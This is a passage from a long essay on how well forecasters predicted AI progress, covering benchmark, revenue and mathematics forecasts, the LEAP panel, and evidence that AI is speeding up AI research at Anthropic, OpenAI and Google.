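| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
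| Americans naming computers and technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not a typical sample. But that half was about as accurate as the respondents who expected this later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's scores (claim 3) and still disagree about AGI, because one of them thinks the scores mean less (claim 4).

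The revenue forecasts were the furthest off. The $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold. Extrapolation would have removed only a small part of this error.

### The LEAP panel

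In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began monthly surveys of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, according to *Introducing LEAP* (FRI, 2025). In the first three surveys, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected models to solve nearly all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of Todd's own and other people's forecasts, reports that the best score was 94% by September 2026. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, also rose faster than most superforecasters expected. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least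 60% on its hard problems by 2030. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 allows a direct comparison with plain extrapolation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR's old doubling time of seven months gives almost the same answer:

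1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

The 135-day doubling time seen in 2025 would have given about 5.6 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel's longer-range forecasts were slower than even the slow trend. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Some may have doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure such a horizon. Those who did not must have expected progress to slow sharply, although every recent change in the trend had been an acceleration.

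Many people misunderstood the question behind one of LEAP's most quoted findings. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but it had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose that scenario, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal credits Yarrow Bouchard with noticing the problem and shows why the difference matters.

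Suppose an expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. If she thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, her best estimate of the panel's vote is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

If she answers 23% instead, she must believe rapid progress has only about a 5% chance. Her answer combines her view of AI with her view of the panel, so you can't tell what she believes from the answer alone. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later admitted he had misread the question.

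FRI corrected its wording but defended the design, saying that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but it can still score the forecasts by counting votes. titotal accepted this as a good reason to include such questions, but recommended also asking for a plain probability. Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, so anyone who expected less had no suitable option. The 23% is therefore poor evidence of what experts believe, though the mistake doesn't affect LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores.

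### The mathematics of 2026

The most striking miss was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the previous year's survey had put this 27 years away, or around 2050. The forecast date moved later in the same year that OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

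OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

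Other groups had expected this sooner than the researchers did, but still later than it happened. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast of 17 people was December 2035, though they were predicting publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which takes longer. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. For 2030 they gave 20%, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*. Todd had given 7% for the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

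Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. If they believed the chance was the same every year, a median about 29 years away implies a 4% chance within 21 months. Events that unlikely do happen, but this miss is more worrying alongside the others, nearly all of which were in the same direction.

Extrapolation would not have helped much here, because a famous problem is either solved or unsolved and so provides no trend to extend. A forecaster could have followed FrontierMath scores, but nobody knew what score would correspond to solving a Millennium problem. Todd had suspected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insight. Forecasts of AGI have the same weakness, because nobody knows what benchmark score would correspond to AGI. The threshold in mathematics was much closer than a thousand researchers thought, but this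 is weak evidence about AGI, since software can't check much of what an AGI would have to do.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In 2025 Todd predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, but AI Digest's respondents had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025. The best score rose from 24% to 41% during 2025, which roughly doubled the odds of solving a problem. Another doubling would have given about 60% by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd's caution seems to explain the gap between 32% and 60%, and faster progress the gap between 60% and 94%. However, part of the rise may come from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after it are not strictly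 comparable.

Todd did better on the 80% time horizon. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, close to what the faster trend implies, and in October he considered this forecast on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The 2025 figure, which also includes xAI, was $30.4 billion. Tripling it gives about $91 billion, and repeating that year's 4.8-fold growth gives $146 billion. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high.

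Ajeya Cotra, who came third among AI Digest's 421 forecasters, also missed. On 14 January 2026, when the record 50% time horizon was Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, Cotra forecast that the best would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she thought it implausible that AI agents would still fail at half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

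If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Opus 4.5's release to the end of 2026, thirteen months later, it would have reached about 18 hours. At 2025's faster rate, doubling every 135 days, it would have reached about 38. Cotra knew that recent progress might be faster than the long-run trend, and her January median fell between the two. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is still the record at the end of the year, the faster trend will have been almost exactly right, while her January median will have been too low and her March guess too high. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, but it suggests that forecasters can overreact to a single noisy result as well as underreact to a trend.

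### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that by the end of 2025 progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%, using newer data.

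The individual predictions varied a good deal in accuracy. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the scenario's published curve, which contained an error.

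These percentages also depend on how the scorers combine the results. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, which is reassuring because they were grading their own work. The events the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, and from about August 2027 to late 2028 at 75%. Both calculations assume that the remaining steps will slip by the same proportion as the early ones, although only the later steps depend on AI speeding up its own development.

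Company leaders also expected too much, but Todd thinks only by a little. He estimates that someone who assumed the leaders' predictions for the next six months would take six to 18 months to come true would have done quite well. The blogger jessicata, a stricter grader who scores AI predictions every year, found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. Amodei had said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which she marked false. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which she marked mostly false.

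The two assessments are compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss if graded by deadline and a near miss for Todd. It matters more whether the delay stays fixed or grows with the length of the forecast. A forecast of AGI in three years, the far end of Hassabis's range, would come true within four years if leaders are never more than a year too early, but could take nine if everything takes up to three times as long as they say.

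### Timid forecasters or a faster trend

| Forecast | Predicted | Plain extrapolation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | 12.7% | probably not far above 7% | 50.3% |
| Revenue, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | $16 billion | at most $19 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | about 60% | 94% by September |
| 80% horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.4 or 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
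| 50% horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | 18 or 38 hours | about 40 hours by November |

MATH scores and revenue both rose faster than their earlier trends, so no one could have forecast them closely by extending those trends in a straight line. These cases support the view that progress is open-ended, since the jump in MATH scores came from a change of method that could not have been predicted from earlier scores.

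The more recent misses came partly from excessive caution. Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or progress would return to the old rate, so he often forecast something in between. He also treated scores as if they rose by equal amounts, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and considers his later forecasts more accurate. This supports the view that progress is predictable, provided that forecasters can recognise a new trend once it has appeared.

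Choosing the right rate was harder than it looks in hindsight. A forecaster who sees two rates of progress has good reason to predict something between them, and the faster rate does not always continue. Some of AI Digest's respondents expected SWE-bench Verified scores to keep climbing steeply because benchmark scores usually do once they start to rise, and their forecasts were too high. Always extrapolating the most recent rate would have worked well for AI in 2025 and 2026, but two years of success can't show that it will keep working.

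### Success on technology, failure on politics

Forecasters have been much worse at predicting how societies will respond to AI than at predicting its technical progress. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. He also got the compute of the largest training run of 2024 about right. But he expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological networks, and AI that changed people's political views, and these mostly did not happen. The results for *AI 2027* are similar. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but in the scenario China has centralised its AI research by mid-2026, whereas in reality its leading companies still compete with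 one another.

AI Digest's respondents made the same kind of mistake, expecting public concern about technology to rise more than three times as high as it did. Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate AI models and overestimate the public's reaction to them, but they correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026.

Nardo thinks that forecasters who built their reputations by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs will lose their advantage, because politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine AI's course. Forecasters can't tell from a graph whether the United States and China will negotiate, or whether a conflict over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. If Nardo is right, a good record of predicting benchmarks supports a forecaster's date for AGI less than it appears to, since a government could slow the training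 that the date depends on.

### What a few related forecasts can show

Many of the forecasts that underestimated progress were wrong for the same reason. Models that reason at length improved mathematics, coding and time horizons together, so a forecaster who failed to foresee these models would have been wrong about all three. Counting each miss separately therefore overstates the evidence that forecasters are always too slow.

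How strongly the four AI outcomes in the XPT favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, favouring the experts by more than 60 to 1. If one underlying advance produced all four, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely, the Olympiad medal. Superforecasters gave that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, which favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. The truth is probably between these two cases, but closer to the single advance.

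Forecasters also influence each other. At least some XPT participants had read Steinhardt's first results and took them as a warning not to underestimate progress again. On the LEAP panel, computer scientists, economists, company employees and policy researchers gave such similar answers that only 7.8% of comparisons between them showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as

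*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasts are worth fewer than two, and a thousand are worth only two.

Selection also distorts the record, and can do so in either direction. People who make bold public predictions about next year are likely to be those who expect the most from AI. jessicata gives this as one reason so many of the predictions she graded were too fast. Researchers, meanwhile, build benchmarks around tasks that models do badly but might soon do well, and retire the ones that models have mastered. A contest built on such benchmarks will therefore include many areas where AI is about to improve quickly. Not all areas are like this, and progress on Steinhardt's test of altered images was slower than forecast.

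Larger records show more clearly how accurate forecasters are in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million forecasting questions and contracts on four platforms. Events mostly happened about as often as the crowds predicted, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. A million questions are enough for researchers to tell bias from bad luck. This is harder with the scored forecasts of AI, because there are only dozens of them and their outcomes depend on a few shared causes.

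None of these forecasts was about the arrival of AGI, so they do not test claim 5 directly. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The experts' past errors do not justify moving this date earlier by a standard amount, because they greatly underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, slightly underestimated it in software and were about right on the wider economy, and AGI involves all three. The record also does not show whose date to trust. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The tournament's next large group of questions comes due in 2030. One of them is whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1%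 chance and domain experts 9%.

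## Evidence from inside AI companies

The scored forecasts mostly concern what AI models can do, but many dates for AGI depend on how much those models will speed up AI research. If better AI helps researchers build still better AI, progress will accelerate, and trends from before this feedback began will be a poor guide. AI companies have the best evidence on how strong the feedback is, because they use their newest models in their own research before anyone else can. Some of that evidence came out in the second half of 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Yet figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that their AI agents still fail at about a fifth of the tasks that would take a person only about ten minutes.

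### How feedback bends a trend

A quantity that grows exponentially has a constant growth rate, so each doubling takes as long as the last. With feedback, the growth rate depends on how far the quantity has already grown. If *A* stands for AI's ability, in some unit such as effective compute, a simple version is

yearly growth rate = *g* × *A*^ε

where *g* is a constant and ε is the strength of the feedback. When ε is zero, growth is exponential. When it is positive, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. A negative ε means that progress gets harder faster than AI can help, so the doublings get longer. Suppose AGI is ten doublings away and the first takes six months:

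| Each doubling takes | ε | Time to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| 10% less | 0.15 | 3.3 years |
| the same time | 0 | 5 years |
| 10% more | −0.14 | 8 years |
| 20% more | −0.26 | 13 years |

The second doubling takes 5.4 months in the "10% less" case and 6.6 months in the "10% more" case. Different ways of analysing METR's time horizons change the doubling time by up to 10%, so after a year a forecaster might be unable to tell the two cases apart, even though the "10% less" case reaches AGI almost five years earlier.

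Faster-than-exponential growth can't last. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first five years, so something has to slow the growth before then. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI can suggest ideas much faster than anyone can build data centres. The easiest ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up. A better training method has no effect on the next round of research until a company has trained a model with it, which can take months.

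Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models on human feedback, expects such limits to matter eventually but sees no evidence that they will slow progress in the next four years. In a lecture that Scott (2026) reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, Christiano compared machine learning to mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade, but he allowed that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on compute.

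Growth can also speed up without any feedback. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing steadily at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the revenue rose, and at those rates the total could never grow more than tenfold a year. A forecaster who saw only the total might have expected growth to keep accelerating indefinitely.

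### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR investigated the feedback at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR did see the unreleased models' benchmark scores.

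METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times that rate. The earlier period was not slow, since the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun to rise faster in 2024.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of that index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly two years of progress, measured at the earlier pace, in one year. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have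 been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in speed. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation much less plausible. A single jump brings a forecast date forward by a fixed amount, but the effect of a lasting increase in speed grows with each year of the forecast.

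METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening note that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details might help its competitors move faster. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. The redactions also cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR reported finding no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

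Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, but Anthropic made only part of it public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

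Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to decide whether progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and whether AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

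METR's conclusion deserves some trust despite the redactions because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But the conclusion is one group's judgement about one company, and it applies to tasks with clear answers rather than to designing evaluations, at which METR rated the newest models only "borderline".

### How much faster researchers must be working

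Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because it mainly helps with algorithms, which are only one part of effective compute. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).

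Improving algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally and the number of chips stays the same, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up faster. A tenfold speed-up would be as if every researcher did ten days' work each day. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

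Other evidence covers an enormous range:

- An earlier METR experiment found that AI made software developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.
- In April 2026 an Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4.
- In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

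Ryan Greenblatt questioned the survey result at the time in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He proposed that a fourfold gain should mean the company would be just as happy if its staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, and he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had drawn a reassuring conclusion from that survey, so the weaknesses of such surveys can favour either side.

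The code figure might still be evidence of higher productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line is as good as before, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple model where coding counts for a third of research output, for example, eight times the code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and agents may well write longer code for the same job.

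A more reliable method is to give people the same task but different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Participants were randomly assigned a model, so enthusiasts could not choose the better one. But this was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure. It also compared two models with each other, so the speed-up over working without AI would presumably be larger.

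Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that progress has sped up but gives AI less of the credit. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more chips as well. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

progress in algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To triple progress with a fixed number of chips, labour has to grow 7.4-fold. If research compute also triples, labour only has to triple, and it then provides 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that by the 80% that METR credits to AI puts AI's share of the gain at 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

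He infers how Anthropic divided its chips from the company's incentives, because it hasn't published the figures. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut his argument, because chips for experiments are a separate budget. One could reply that AI still caused the acceleration if it was the reason for buying the extra chips. But the need for extra chips still matters for a forecast. A company can run many copies of a better AI researcher as soon as it has trained one, but it can't triple its chips every few months, so feedback that needs both better AI and more chips will be slower than feedback that needs only better AI.

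### How the AI Futures Project turns a speed-up into a date

The AI Futures Project has built the best-known model of this feedback. The model simulates how AI automates coding and then research, and its authors forecast three main milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.
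- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the three to AGI, though more demanding than most definitions.

At first the model used METR's time horizons to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, so someone had to choose the horizon at which AI could replace programmers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required from three years to one year, at 80% success, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together with a faster doubling time and results from new models, this moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

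In August the group changed its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. They now prefer to measure *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

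time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 delays this by less than four months. The current uplift affects the date more because it is so uncertain. With an uplift of 1.2, the top of METR's experimental range, the date moves to May 2029. With an uplift of 4, from Anthropic's survey, it moves to September 2027.

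The full model's forecasts differed somewhat from the authors' own judgement. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. All three forecasters assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

METR published its assessment less than three months later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the boldest, the chance of such a large effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The group now expects SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and its members give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Before the update, Kokotajlo,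 then the most bullish, had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's speed-up per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | late 2027 |
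| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The five dates are close together, but they are not independent forecasts. The methods draw heavily on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of them, so if either is misleading, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The first method also keeps only the few model runs that matched November's surprising figure. This works well if the model is basically right and its settings were off, but if the model left something out, those runs could match the figure by accident and be wrong about everything afterwards. Lifland and colleagues say that their search for the cause of the error is highly preliminary and that they have not reached strong conclusions.

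### Surprised by their own trend

Forecasters who rely on trends were among those most surprised. Greenblatt, whose estimates had influenced the AI Futures Project, had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, and points out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 alongside its Opus 5.5 model six weeks before METR's assessment. People inside the companies had been warning of this for some time, so anyone who believed them already had part of the information.

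The surprise supports both sides of the wider dispute. Forecasters predicted that this feedback would begin, and roughly when, which is more than someone who thought the future of AI unknowable would have expected. But they had also built a model specifically to estimate the feedback's strength, and the actual strength fell in the most extreme 4% of outcomes from the model's boldest version. They identified the right mechanism but misjudged its strength, which the date depends on.

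A small calculation shows how much. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI had been speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, compared with 1.7-fold in November. The part of the pace due to AI then grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5 times, in six months. If it grows 3.5 times again, AI will be speeding up progress about 3.5-fold by May 2027. But if the true figure for May 2026 was 1.4, the part due to AI grew only 1.75 times, and repeating that growth gives about 2.2-fold:

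| AI's effect in May 2026 | November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 3.5-fold | 9.6-fold |
| 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.1-fold |

Nobody can measure AI's effect precisely enough to distinguish a 1.2-fold effect from a 1.4-fold one. METR's plausible range for the overall pace, 1.3 to 3, is many times wider than that difference. If AI's share is 80% throughout the range, its effect in November could have been anywhere from 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold. At the low end, the effect may not have grown since May, which would leave no growth to extrapolate.

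### Ten-minute tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more about its internal use of AI than Anthropic has. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents (Fortune, 2026), or about $150,000 over a working year. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

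OpenAI published a second instalment, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", on 18 November. It covers the company's spending on agents, how researchers divide their time, and outputs such as code, experiments and ECI scores. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the report shows that agents complete 46% of the tasks researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours.

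Three days later Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used these data to argue that the best-known AI forecasts are badly wrong. For Google he used figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October. Naam asked how long a task can be before agents' success rate on it falls below 80%, and compared the answer with what benchmark trends imply:

| Estimate of the 80% time horizon | Times OpenAI's internal figure | Times Google's internal figure |
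|---|---|---|
| From the ECI scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| From the original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the best ECI score on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam blames the way developers build benchmarks. Benchmarks need answers that a program can mark right or wrong, so they favour tidy problems, while researchers give agents whatever work they have.

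Naam addresses three objections from critics in an addendum. One is that ECI may be the wrong measure. He uses ECI scores to estimate how the models would do on METR's tasks, and an error in that conversion would distort the ratios. But the error would have to be very large, and the comparison with *AI 2027* doesn't use ECI. METR directly measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos in May, which is still about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

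Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, so their data show little about how much AI can speed up research. METR's figures give this some support, since the acceleration was 1.9-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold with all developers included. Anthropic's lead might explain part of the gap in the last row of the table, where the benchmark estimate is for the best model from any company. It can't explain the gap in the first row, which compares each company's models with benchmark estimates for those same models. Naam wants Anthropic to publish comparable data and calls its redactions "irresponsible".

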